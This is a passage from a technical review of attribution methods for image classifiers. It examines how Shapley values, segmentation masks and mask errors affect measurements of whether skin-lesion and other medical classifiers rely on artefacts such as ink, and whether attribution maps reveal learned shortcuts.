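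Their method first uses SAM to divide the picture into segments. It then hides various combinations of segments, records the classifier's outputs, and trains a small surrogate model to imitate the classifier on that one picture. The surrogate receives a list of which segments are visible, estimates the features that the classifier would compute, and passes them to a copy of the classifier's last layer. Finally, the method estimates Shapley values from 50,000 samples of the surrogate's output.

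Running this many samples through the original network took more than 24 hours per picture, compared with about four minutes for the surrogate. A plain linear surrogate was faster still, at 36 seconds for one set of everyday photographs, but its explanations scored 78.1% on an insertion test, compared with 81.8% for the other surrogate. The test starts with a blank picture, reveals segments from most to least important, and averages the classifier's confidence over these steps. A higher score means the top segments restore the prediction sooner.

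In the main comparison on the same collection, Explain Any Concept scored 83.4% and the next-best method, LIME, scored 76.6%. The gap was small on a deletion test, which hides the most important segments first, so lower scores are better. Explain Any Concept scored 23.8% and its closest competitor 25.3%. Six graduate students also compared explanations, with three judging each of 200 pictures. For 137 pictures, at least two of the three found Explain Any Concept's explanation the easiest to understand.

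The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Shapley values, because the main competitors used superpixels (small patches of similar colour) while Explain Any Concept used whole objects. Revealing a whole dog at once raises the confidence for "dog" faster than revealing it in pieces. One competitor, KernelSHAP, also estimates Shapley values but scored only 64.5% on superpixels.

Hinns and Martens point out that SAM's segments have no names, so software cannot average the values for an artefact such as ink over a dataset. A separate ink mask solves this. Sun and colleagues warn that SAM may segment unfamiliar types of image less well, which would make the explanations worse.

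### Organs and shapes as players

Brioso and colleagues compared dividing a CT scan into whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks cut along organ boundaries. They studied a segmentation model that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen, so the score was either the agreement with the model's original outline or the amount of tissue it wrongly included.

The team hid regions from the most to the least important, then in reverse order, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves on a normalised scale. A larger gap means the values separate important regions from unimportant ones.

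| Division | Gap for agreement with the outline | Gap for wrongly included tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Whole organs | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Regular blocks | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Blocks cut along organ boundaries | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Regular blocks did best on agreement, partly because some of them contained the tissue the model was outlining. Hiding that tissue ruins the outline but reveals little about what else the model uses. Blocks that followed organ boundaries were better at locating the causes of false positives. These results come from only eight scans, so the ranking is tentative. The equivalent mistake with skin photographs would be to use a square that contains both ink and lesion, because its value cannot show which of them mattered.

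*MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses geometric shapes, such as round clock faces and rectangular street signs, as players. It can describe these shapes without a vision-language model. But it might describe a circle of ink and a round mole the same way, so an ink study would still need a mask to tell them apart.

### When the average hides a change of sign

Ink might raise the melanoma score on bare skin but lower it beside an obvious melanoma. Suppose the scores are 0.10 for bare skin, 0.50 for ink only, 0.80 for the lesion only and 0.70 for both. Ink adds 0.40 on bare skin and subtracts 0.10 when the lesion is present. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, +0.15, even though removing the ink from the photograph with both would raise the score.

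Nagarajan and colleagues produced this reversal by training networks to recognise dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and no bird pictures. For each network, they selected 100 cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when the cat was clear. In one network, the marker raised the cat logit by an average of 0.35 in the weakest fifth of partial pictures and lowered it by 0.37 in the strongest fifth. The patches covered by the marker still had a positive average Shapley value of 0.22.

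The team found similar cases in ordinary photographs. Adding a flag to a partial picture that already gave strong evidence of a flagpole reduced the "flagpole" logit from 9.87 to 7.05, yet the flag's Shapley value was +3.76. The researchers searched for these cases, so the examples do not show how common reversals are. The researchers also required a region to help on average in the weakest 70% of partial pictures, which made a positive Shapley value likely.

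They recommend dividing the payoff with the least core instead. This method also shares out the whole total, but it limits how far any group of regions can fall below the score it would get alone. It finds the smallest ε for which every group's shares add up to at least its own score minus ε. In the marker experiment, this reduced the average for marker patches from 0.22 to 0.04 in one network and from 0.42 to −0.22 in the other.

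The least core would not help with the two-region example. After subtracting the bare-skin score, ink alone is worth 0.40, the lesion alone 0.70, and both together 0.60. The smallest possible ε is 0.25, which gives ink a share of 0.15, the same as its Shapley value. In the earlier example, where ink and lesion reinforce each other, any share for ink between 0.20 and 0.50 satisfies the least core, so the method doesn't give a single value.

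### Which numbers to report

Very different classifiers can have the same Shapley values. In all three rows below, ink gets 0.35 and the lesion 0.45.

| Bare skin | Ink only | Lesion only | Both | Adding ink to bare skin | Removing ink from the full photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.50 | −0.20 |

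With a threshold of 0.5, removing the ink changes the diagnosis only for the classifier in the top row. The bottom classifier would flag ink on bare skin as melanoma. In the middle classifier, the ink and the lesion don't interact, so the ink's Shapley value equals the effect of each edit.

The Shapley value is a good summary when researchers want to divide a score among many regions and have no reason to treat one as coming before another. For a question about a particular situation, an edit that reproduces that situation is better. Removing the ink suits questions about clinical use, where photographs contain lesions, while adding ink to bare skin shows whether ink alone can trigger a positive prediction.

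With only two regions, publishing all four scores takes little space and lets readers calculate all of these figures. For a dataset, a report should give the spread of the interaction as well as its average. If ink and lesion reinforce each other in half of the photographs and duplicate each other in the rest, the average may be zero even though neither edit alone describes any photograph well.

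## How the result depends on the mask

Region scores, edits and Shapley values for ink all need a mask. If the mask includes some skin or misses some ink, the result applies to the wrong pixels, and a better attribution method can't fix that.

### Where masks come from

Hand-drawn masks are usually the most trustworthy, but they depend on rules about what counts as ink. Wegley and colleagues traced black, purple, green, red and blue ink on skin, on hair and on the lesion itself. They don't report how closely two people's tracings of the same mark agreed. Their archive also stores hair and rulers in one mask, so anyone who wants a score for rulers alone has to separate the two first.

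Where ink crosses a lesion, someone must decide whether those pixels count as ink, lesion or both. Hinns and Martens allow a pixel to belong to several regions. The pixel's attribution then counts toward each of them, so the regions' sums may not add up to the total for the image.

A colour rule, which selects every pixel within a chosen range of hue and brightness, is faster than drawing the mask by hand and needs no training. But black ink can be as dark as a mole, and blue ink can resemble the blue-grey pigment in some melanomas.

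A trained segmentation model can use shape as well as colour, but it also learns the mistakes in its example masks. For *A skin lesion hair mask dataset with fine-grained annotations*, Hossain, Singha Roy and colleagues (2023) drew hair masks for 500 dermoscopic images. They say their masks, unlike those in existing collections, contain no ruler marks, bubbles or ink. A model trained on the other collections could therefore learn to label ink as hair. The rendered images of Sizikova and colleagues come with exact masks, which avoid such mistakes.

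Newer models find whatever the user names. Hinns and Martens gave the names of body parts and objects to one such model, DINO-X, and mention Grounded SAM as another. SAM 3, a later version of the Segment Anything Model, also accepts a phrase or an example region. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) explains that a single prompt of either kind marks every matching region in the picture, whereas a prompt giving only a position marks one object. Phrase and example prompts should therefore suit ink, which often consists of several separate marks.

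Researchers can also derive a mask from the classifier they are examining, but then the mask and the score are no longer independent.

### The ink study's masks

Pfau and colleagues combined colour rules with a trained model. They wrote three rules that selected ink by hue and intensity, applied each to 300 photographs, and chose the best mask for each photograph by eye. They then blurred the edges of the ink regions to reflect uncertainty about where the ink ended. They trained BiSeNet, a real-time segmentation network, on these 300 masks and used it to label the rest of the collection.

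The team reviewed BiSeNet's masks by eye and judged that it performed at human level on 95% of images. They did not have time to draw masks by hand and measure its accuracy pixel by pixel. A 5% failure rate would affect about 630 of the 12,563 photographs, but the team doesn't say what the failures looked like or which diagnoses they affected. A reviewer would notice a missed circle of ink but could easily overlook an extra rim a few pixels wide.

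The masks affected the ink scores and also determined which photographs counted as inked, which went into each training set, and which pixels stayed visible when the team blanked out everything except ink. If BiSeNet labelled part of a dark lesion as ink, that part remained in the supposedly lesion-free pictures. This could help explain why the baseline network kept its original prediction for 52% of these pictures.

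Two of the study's other results suggest that such mistakes were not widespread. The network trained only on the blanked pictures did no better than always choosing the most common class, though any leftover pieces of lesion should have helped it. BiSeNet also found ink least often in moles, melanomas and seborrheic keratoses, which tend to be the most pigmented. If it had often mistaken pigment for ink, it would have reported ink in more of them.

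### How well current models find hair, rulers and ink

Two common measures compare a model's mask with a hand-drawn one:

IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in either mask

Dice = 2 × pixels in both masks / (pixels in one mask + pixels in the other)

IoU stands for intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index. Both measures run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks.

Wegley and colleagues made their hair and ruler masks with ChimeraNet, for which they cite an accuracy of 98.23% on the HAM collection but an IoU of only 0.65. The figures differ because most pixels are not hair. If both figures cover the same pixels, the model correctly marked hair on about 3.3% of the image and was wrong on another 1.8%. A mask that marked no hair would have been about 95% to 97% accurate. Pixel accuracy is therefore a poor measure for any thin artefact, including ink.

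The average also depends on how researchers combine the images. *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images* (2026) reports that its best model had a Dice score of 0.83 with all pixels pooled and 0.77 when averaged over images. The model did worse on photographs with few or very fine hairs, and sometimes mistook clothing fibres or debris for hair. The 0.77 figure is the relevant one for a study that averages per-image ink scores.

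A ruler mask can be checked without a hand-drawn one because ruler ticks are evenly spaced. *GraphDerm* (2025), which embeds rulers in synthesised skin images, plots how often pairs of mask pixels lie a given distance apart. The plot has clear peaks if the mask is good, but not if it is noisy. The same check would not work for ink, which has no regular spacing.

The closest comparison for ink comes from pathology, where doctors write on glass slides. *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images* (2024) reports a mean Dice score of 0.912 for the eight test slides with pen marks. But the model found ink on eight of the 32 slides that had none. The Dice score doesn't reflect these errors because the researchers calculated it only on slides with ink. Five of the false detections covered only about a hundred pixels, while every real marking covered more than ten thousand,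 so ignoring detections below a thousand pixels would have removed those five without losing any real markings.

Models that take text prompts have so far given uneven results on medical images. *Medical SAM3* (2026) finds that text alone works especially poorly for small, thin or faint targets. Ruler ticks and many ink lines fit this description. On dermoscopic images, the original SAM 3 also marked irrelevant parts of the background, but the version retrained on medical images did not. *MedSAM3* (2025) reports that adding a box around the target to the text prompt substantially improved SAM 3's results.

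An earlier model for skin lesions depended even more on such boxes. According to *CAMEO*, a version of the original Segment Anything Model adapted to skin reached an IoU of 0.785 with boxes but only about 0.16 without them. But drawing the boxes by hand takes up much of the labour that the model saves. These tests also used lesions and other medical targets, so researchers still need to test a model on ink before using it to measure ink.

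### What mask errors do to a score

Suppose a photograph has 100 ink pixels with an attribution of 0.9 each, surrounded by skin pixels with 0.1 each.

| What the mask contains | Mean | Sum | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ink and nothing else | 0.90 | 90 | 1.00 |
| All the ink and 50 skin pixels | 0.63 | 95 | 0.80 |
| A random half of the ink | 0.90 | 45 | 0.67 |
| A random half of the ink and 50 skin pixels | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 |

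Wrongly marking fifty skin pixels as ink lowers the mean by almost a third but barely changes the sum, because skin has so little attribution. A mask that misses a random half of the ink halves the sum and leaves the mean unchanged. This second mask has the lower Dice score but gives the correct mean, so a Dice score does not indicate how wrong an ink score is.

Two other measures are more useful. Precision, p, is the share of the mask that really is ink, and recall, r, is the share of the ink that the mask contains. If the model misses ink at random, then

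measured mean = p × true ink mean + (1 − p) × mean of the false pixels

measured sum = r × true ink sum + sum of the false pixels

In the second row of the table, precision is 2/3, so the measured mean is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.63.

Models rarely miss ink at random, because faint ink is harder to find. Suppose half the ink is dark and scores 1.1, while the other half is faded and scores 0.7. The true mean is still 0.9, but a model that finds only the dark half gives a mean of 1.1.

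False detections on photographs without ink can distort a dataset average even more. If a model behaved like the pathology model, half of the 16 photographs it counted as inked would have no ink. If the real ink scored 0.9 and the skin mistaken for ink scored 0.1, the average score would be 0.50. Removing the five smallest false detections would raise it to 0.68. Missed or false detections also change how often a region appears, which can change its rank.

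### Errors confined to one diagnosis

If mask errors are equally common in every diagnosis, they may change all the scores by similar amounts and leave their order unchanged. Errors in only one diagnosis can create a false difference between diagnoses.

Suppose every photograph, whether of a melanoma or a mole, has 100 ink pixels, each with an attribution of 0.9. The segmentation model masks the ink exactly in photographs of moles, but in every photograph of a melanoma it also adds 50 pixels of dark pigment to the ink mask.

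| Attribution of the pigment pixels | Ink score for moles | Ink score for melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

In the last row, the classifier relies heavily on pigment, as it should, but the result looks like extra reliance on ink for melanoma. More photographs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The high ink scores for melanoma in the ink study may have the same cause.

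Comparing two networks on the same masks removes part of the problem. Suppose ink scores 0.9 in one network and 0.5 in the other, and skin scores 0.1 in both. With 50 false skin pixels, the measured means are 0.63 and 0.37. The first network still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from 0.40 to 0.27. But if the false pixels are pigment and one network relies on pigment more than the other, the comparison can even rank them in the wrong order.

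Mask errors can also differ between groups of patients. *CAMEO* notes that Otsu's method, which separates light from dark pixels at an automatically chosen threshold, assumes that the lesion is the darkest part of the picture. The method may work less well on dark skin, which contrasts less with a lesion. A brightness rule for black ink would have the same weakness, so ink scores might differ by skin tone even if the classifier relied on ink equally for all patients.

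### Edges and thin lines

Attribution often peaks at the edge of an object, so the exact position of a mask's boundary matters. Hinns and Martens widened their masks by two pixels for this reason and because the segmentation model tended to draw masks slightly too small.

Widening a mask by two pixels on each side changes a large region very little, but it can change a thin one a lot. A round lesion 100 pixels across grows by about 8% in area. An ink line four pixels wide becomes eight pixels wide, so half of its mask is now skin. If the attribution is 0.9 on ink and 0.1 on skin, widening lowers the line's mean from 0.9 to 0.5. If the attribution stays at 0.9 for two pixels beyond the ink, the mean remains 0.9 and the sum doubles.

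The best width therefore depends on the attribution method and the purpose. Grad-CAM's coarse grid gives ink and the skin next to it similar scores, so two extra pixels hardly affect the mean. For an editing test, it is usually safer to make the mask slightly too wide, as Nauta and colleagues did, because leftover ink can still influence the classifier.

### Hiding or keeping the lungs and the optic disc

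Sourget and colleagues tested how the shape and size of a mask affect what a network can learn. They used 93,203 chest X-rays and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. A segmentation model drew the lung masks for the X-rays. For the eye photographs, experts had outlined the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the network's task was to recognise glaucoma, a disease that damages this nerve.

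The researchers trained separate networks on complete images and on four masked versions, which hid or kept the lungs or disc using either the exact outline or a rectangular box. When they trained and tested on the same version, the AUROC for fluid around the lungs was between 0.85 and 0.93. The lowest AUROC for pneumonia was 0.74, from networks trained on images with the lung box hidden. Simple models given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using other information from outside the box as well.

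A radiology resident with five years' experience also examined masked X-rays. The resident found only two of the 35 cases of disease in the images with the lungs hidden. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when the mask follows the lungs exactly. The resident's result makes it less likely that the networks were using ordinary medical signs outside the lungs, although the resident saw few images and had no information about how the X-rays were taken.

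The results for the eye photographs were closer to those expected of a sound classifier. The middle column below gives the AUROC when training and test images had the same masking. The last column gives the same networks' results on complete photographs from another collection.

| Visible during training | Same masking | Another collection, complete photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete photograph | 0.68 | 0.65 |
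| Everything outside the disc's outline | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Everything outside the box | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Only the inside of the box | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Only the inside of the outline | 0.78 | 0.53 |

With the box hidden, the networks did no better than chance. But they did better with only the area inside the disc's exact outline than with the complete photograph, perhaps because the outline makes the size of the disc obvious. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, which doctors look for by comparing the disc with the cup, a hollow inside it.

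To test whether mask size mattered, the team widened the masks in steps for one class at a time. For networks trained on the disc alone, the AUROC reached 1.0 at the smallest step and stayed there. A small mask error in only one diagnosis can therefore make a classifier appear perfect. For networks trained with the disc hidden, widening the masks of the glaucoma images also raised the AUROC at first.

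The team widened the lung masks too, this time for every X-ray, and tested the networks trained on complete images. When the mask hid the lungs, performance for most conditions fell most sharply only after the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, performance stayed above chance until nothing was visible. When only the area inside the mask was visible, that area had to extend well beyond the lungs before performance came close to that on complete images. A single mask size would not have shown how far from the lungs the useful information lay.

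Tests on X-rays from another collection are harder to interpret. These AUROCs are again for complete images.

| Visible during training | Collapsed lung tissue | Enlarged heart | Fluid around the lungs | Pneumonia | Air around the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete X-ray | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Everything outside the lungs' outline | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Everything outside the box | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
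| Only the inside of the box | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Only the inside of the outline | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Networks trained without the lungs did little better than chance, as expected if they had learned shortcuts specific to the first collection. But networks trained on the lungs alone did almost as badly. Training on any of the four masked versions also left the networks unprepared for complete images, so the drop in performance may not be due to shortcuts.

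Masking the lungs along their exact outline leaves a lung-shaped hole, and disease can change the shape of that hole. Masking them with a box hides the shape but also covers the heart, which removes real evidence of an enlarged heart.

The lung masks were sometimes wrong. Sourget and colleagues kept only masks with an estimated Dice score above 0.7 but still found one that extended outside the chest. Filtering by an automatic quality score reduces such errors but does not replace looking at a sample of the masks.

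### Masks made from the classifier itself

A classifier's internal activations can also supply a mask, which saves drawing one. Pahde and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They fitted a linear probe to one layer, which gave a direction in the layer that represents the artefact.
2. They multiplied each image's activations by this direction and used LRP to trace the result back to the pixels.
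3. They turned the resulting map into a mask by keeping the pixels above an automatically chosen threshold.

The tests used artificially added artefacts, so the true masks were known. For the black circle around melanoma images, the IoU was low for every layer and network design tested. The networks responded mainly to the circle's border, so the mask produced by the method missed most of the black area. Earlier layers located the circle better, while middle layers worked better for a timestamp added to pictures of the digestive tract.

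Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the method failed. If a network uses only the border of a circle, a map of what it uses should show only the border. But such a map is unsuitable as a mask for measuring reliance, because the pixels in it depend on the network being measured.

Suppose 40 of 100 ink pixels have an attribution of 2.1 and the other 60 have 0.1, so the mean over all the ink is 0.9. A mask made from the network's own responses might include only the 40 strong pixels, which would give a mean of 2.1. The sum would change less, from 90 to 84. If another network ignored ink, its mask might be empty or cover something else, so the two networks' scores would not be measured over the same region.

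The method is still useful for finding artefacts that people have missed. Pahde and colleagues ranked images by how strongly their activations pointed in the artefact's direction, and found rulers in some of the highest-ranked images that had no ruler label. Someone could rank images in the same way to look for ink that a segmentation model had failed to detect, then draw the masks independently.

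*CAMEO* takes its lesion masks from attribution maps. It averages maps from Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, keeps the highest-scoring 40% of pixels, and cleans up the result to form one connected region. These masks had a mean IoU of 0.422 with 2,332 lesion outlines drawn by dermatologists. Masks from Otsu's brightness threshold, which doesn't use the classifier, reached 0.552. However, very poor overlap (an IoU below 0.1) was less common with the attribution masks, at 4.1% of images compared with 6.8% for Otsu.

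The classifier's shortcuts can carry over into these masks. The researchers had to set all attribution in the upper right corner to zero to keep the ruler there out of the "lesion" mask. Even then, the masks matched melanomas slightly less well (mean Dice score 0.545) than other lesions (0.576). The researchers wanted the masks for changing the background during training, where they value knowing what the classifier uses. Using the same masks to measure how much attribution falls on the lesion would be circular, because they consist largely of the pixels with the most attribution.

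### Cues that no mask can hold

Some cues have no location. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied a skin classifier built on CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures paired with text. They divided the model's internal description of each image into components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Two of the most influential components for the "non-melanoma" output responded to a red or pink tint in the background.

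The team then added red to the test images. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two fell only from about 74% to 71%, so an overall figure would have hidden most of the change. This fits Rane and colleagues' finding that a red cast accompanies benign moles in the 2019 ISIC collection.

A mask cannot isolate a tint that covers the whole picture, because the mask must also cover the whole picture and so contains 100% of the attribution whether or not the classifier uses the tint. Pahde and colleagues had the same problem when they brightened chest X-rays of enlarged hearts to create a shortcut. They gave no region score for the brightness and instead measured how accuracy changed when they brightened images from every class.

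Editing works for these cues, although the edit is less specific than removing ink. Adding red to a whole photograph also reddens the lesion, where redness can be a sign of disease. Dreyer and colleagues trained a second classifier after adding random amounts of the red component to the image descriptions. Adding red to the test images then reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. The red component counted slightly towards melanoma in this classifier, which they consider valid if the component responds to redness in the lesion.

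### Testing whether the conclusion survives other masks

An ink study can test its conclusion by repeating the calculation with different masks, without retraining the classifier.

The first repeat uses a second segmentation model that is likely to make different mistakes. For the ink study, a model trained on hand-drawn masks would be better than a colour rule, because BiSeNet learned from colour rules and both might mistake the same pigment for ink. If the mean falls with the second model but the sum barely changes, the new mask probably includes more skin. If the sum halves but the mean does not, the new mask probably misses some ink.

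The next repeats use versions of every mask widened and shrunk by a pixel or two. The amount should depend on the width of the ink, since shrinking a four-pixel line by two pixels on each side deletes it. If melanoma has the highest ink score at every mask width, the result doesn't depend on exactly where the edges lie. If the order changes, the difference between diagnoses may come from pixels at the boundary.

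Neither repeat can detect mistakes that all the masks share, so someone also has to check a random sample by hand. The sample should include photographs in which the model found no ink, and enough photographs of each diagnosis to reveal failures. If the model fails on 5% of melanomas, a random sample of 20 melanomas has a 36% chance of containing no failures, but a sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance.

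Drawing exact masks for this sample gives the precision and recall for each diagnosis, as well as the average attribution of the false pixels. Researchers can then estimate the true mean:

corrected mean = [measured mean − (1 − p) × mean of the false pixels] / p

In the melanoma example with pigment at 1.5, precision is 2/3 and the measured mean is 1.10. The corrected mean is (1.10 − 1/3 × 1.5) / (2/3) = 0.90, the same as for moles. The correction assumes that the ink the model found is typical of all the ink. If the model mostly missed faded lines, researchers would have to calculate the ink score directly from the hand-drawn masks.

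## Whether attribution inside the region tracks what the model learned

A perfect mask guarantees only that a score covers the right pixels. To conclude from a high ink score that a network learned ink as a cue, researchers must also assume that the attribution map reflects how the network computes its output, and that high attribution on ink means the network learned to link ink with a diagnosis.

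These assumptions can fail separately. If an attribution method mostly traced sharp edges, ink would score highly however the network used it. A map that reflected the network perfectly could still mislead readers about what the network had learned. Nauta and colleagues' retrained network responded to coloured patches that were absent from its training images, so such a map would give those patches high attribution even though the network had never learned them as a cue.

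### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this chain of reasoning on networks that tell cats from dogs. They took 4,800 photographs of each animal and a pale, translucent watermark that covers about 12% of the picture. They prepared three versions of the collection:

- Tied to the animal: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark.
- Unrelated to the animal: half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
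- Absent: no photograph has it.

For each version, they trained simple convolutional networks from five sets of starting weights on each of five random splits of the data. The table shows the average AUROC for each kind of network on each kind of test data.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with tied watermarks | Tested with unrelated watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
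| Unrelated | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with tied watermarks had learned a shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. They had also learned to recognise cats and dogs, since they reached 0.86 on images without a watermark. A classifier that used only the watermark could not exceed 0.80 even on the tied data.

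The team then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. For each copy, they used absolute attribution scores to calculate the watermark's ratio to the image average. If attribution showed which cues the networks had learned, this ratio should have been clearly higher for the networks trained with tied watermarks. The table shows the ratios for the watermarked copies, averaged over cats and dogs. Deconvolution, an older method, passes the output back through the layers and keeps only positive signals.

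| Attribution method | Tied | Unrelated | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP with a small constant | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP favouring positive contributions | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

For the copies without the watermark, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and kind of network. So the watermark received extra attribution however the network was trained, and it received the most in networks trained only on images without watermarks. The results were similar when the team put the watermark in a random place in each photograph.

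The maps also gave the space left empty by a missing watermark attribution close to the image average, even though the empty space was a cue. When a watermark in a fixed position is tied to dogs, its absence suggests a cat as strongly as its presence suggests a dog.

The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was linked to the animal in the training data explained only 2% to 3%.

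This second figure understates the effect of training, because the calculation pools photographs with and without the watermark. Training made little difference where there was no watermark, and the large gap between the two kinds of photograph adds variation that training cannot explain. The published averages and standard errors imply that training would explain roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among watermarked photographs alone. All five methods also gave a higher ratio for tied than for unrelated watermarks, so the maps did contain some trace of the shortcut. But the difference was only 0.1 to 0.3, too small to recognise from a single network's score.

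### Edges, brightness and unfamiliar objects

Clark and colleagues also calculated the ratio for two maps that don't use a network. One scored each pixel by its brightness. The other used a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours. On watermarked photographs, brightness gave a ratio of 1.4 and the edge filter gave 1.7. Four of the five attribution methods also gave 1.7 for networks trained with unrelated watermarks.

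Reversing the brightness coding helps to separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, because the edge filter gives the same result under both codings. Deconvolution and the LRP variant that favours positive contributions still gave the watermark extra attribution, so they seem to respond mainly to edges. The drop for Gradient SHAP and, in most cases, integrated gradients suggests an effect of brightness instead, since both multiply gradients by pixel values when the baseline is black.

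In a second experiment, the researchers created a much stronger shortcut by darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle photographs, in each case across the whole image. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the category. Four of the methods still gave lightness more attribution in brightened photographs and less in darkened ones, however the network was trained. The exception was Deconvolution, which gave lightness extra attribution in altered photographs only if the network had learned the shortcut.

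*Feature salience* concludes that conspicuous features of the test image are the main influence on attribution, but does not completely rule out that learning or the watermark's novelty also contributes. It gives less support to the idea that the networks treated the watermark as a suppressor, because that should have produced higher ratios after training with unrelated watermarks than after training with none.

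The maps could be correct even though the ratios were high in the networks trained without watermarks. These networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs in the test set had a watermark, so the unfamiliar object did affect their output, and a faithful map would show this. But it would be a mistake to infer from the high ratios that the networks had learned the watermark as a cue.

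The networks trained with unrelated watermarks give a better reason to doubt the maps. Their AUROC was about 0.89 on all three test sets, which suggests that the watermark hardly affected their performance, yet it received 1.7 times the average attribution. The networks may still have depended on those pixels, because the watermark can cover part of the animal, and a network then has to account for the watermark to recognise what is underneath. The researchers had every test photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have measured how much each network's output changed. Without that measurement, we cannot tell whether the attribution was false or reflected real dependence.

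The experiments used one simple network design and the attribution methods' default settings. They also lacked outlines of the animals, so they could not show whether the cat or dog scored higher than the watermark.

### Earlier tests with random weights and planted artefacts

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had raised similar doubts with their sanity checks in 2018. They randomised a network's weights or its training labels and checked whether the attribution maps changed. A method whose maps barely change cannot be showing what the network learned, and some common methods failed for this reason. Passing these checks is little evidence that a method can detect reliance on ink, because its maps could change completely when the weights are randomised and still give ink the same attribution in a biased network and an unbiased one.

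Later researchers planted artefacts in the training images to test whether attribution maps revealed them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, pointed out that a network may ignore the artefact and use the rest of the picture. They therefore gave photographs of birds random labels and altered only those with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark. Since nothing else predicted the label, any network with more than 95% accuracy must have used the alteration, and nearly all of its attribution should have fallen on it.

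None of the five methods they tested consistently came close. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On average, it put 69% of its absolute attribution in the altered area when that area covered 40% of the image. For watermarks, the share SHAP put in the altered area also rose as the networks became more accurate during training, as it should. For other methods and other alterations, the trend was weak or noisy.

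Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used an editing test to confirm which networks relied on an artefact. They added a hospital tag to images and counted how many predictions switched to the category that the tag accompanied in training. They called a network biased if more than 85% switched and clean if fewer than 10% did. They then compared each network's maps with an ideal map that gave attribution only to the tag. The table shows the similarity for hand X-rays and dog photographs, where 1 means identical.

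| Attribution method | Hands, biased | Hands, clean | Dogs, biased | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation (discards negative signals) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the clean networks' maps resembled the ideal map about as closely as the biased networks' maps did. Unfamiliarity with the tag is a weaker explanation here than in the experiment with cats and dogs, because the tag rarely changed a clean network's answer, though it could still have changed the scores.

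The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a network for use. The median rating for biased networks was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. Telling people about possible artefacts did not lower either rating. The only group that clearly rejected the biased networks, with a median of 2, knew about the artefacts and saw concept activation scores instead of maps.

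Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that such similarity values are hard to interpret. In their own simple test, maps of pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the ideal map. They proposed training a classifier to predict from a single map whether a network had learned a shortcut. For each of three artefacts, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean networks to recognise simple shapes, and reserved 30 of each for the final test. The classifier was right for 80% of maps when the artefact was a small square, 83% for a stripe, and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. Attribution maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people don't notice. Averaging over a region might also lose this information, because it discards the pattern inside the region.

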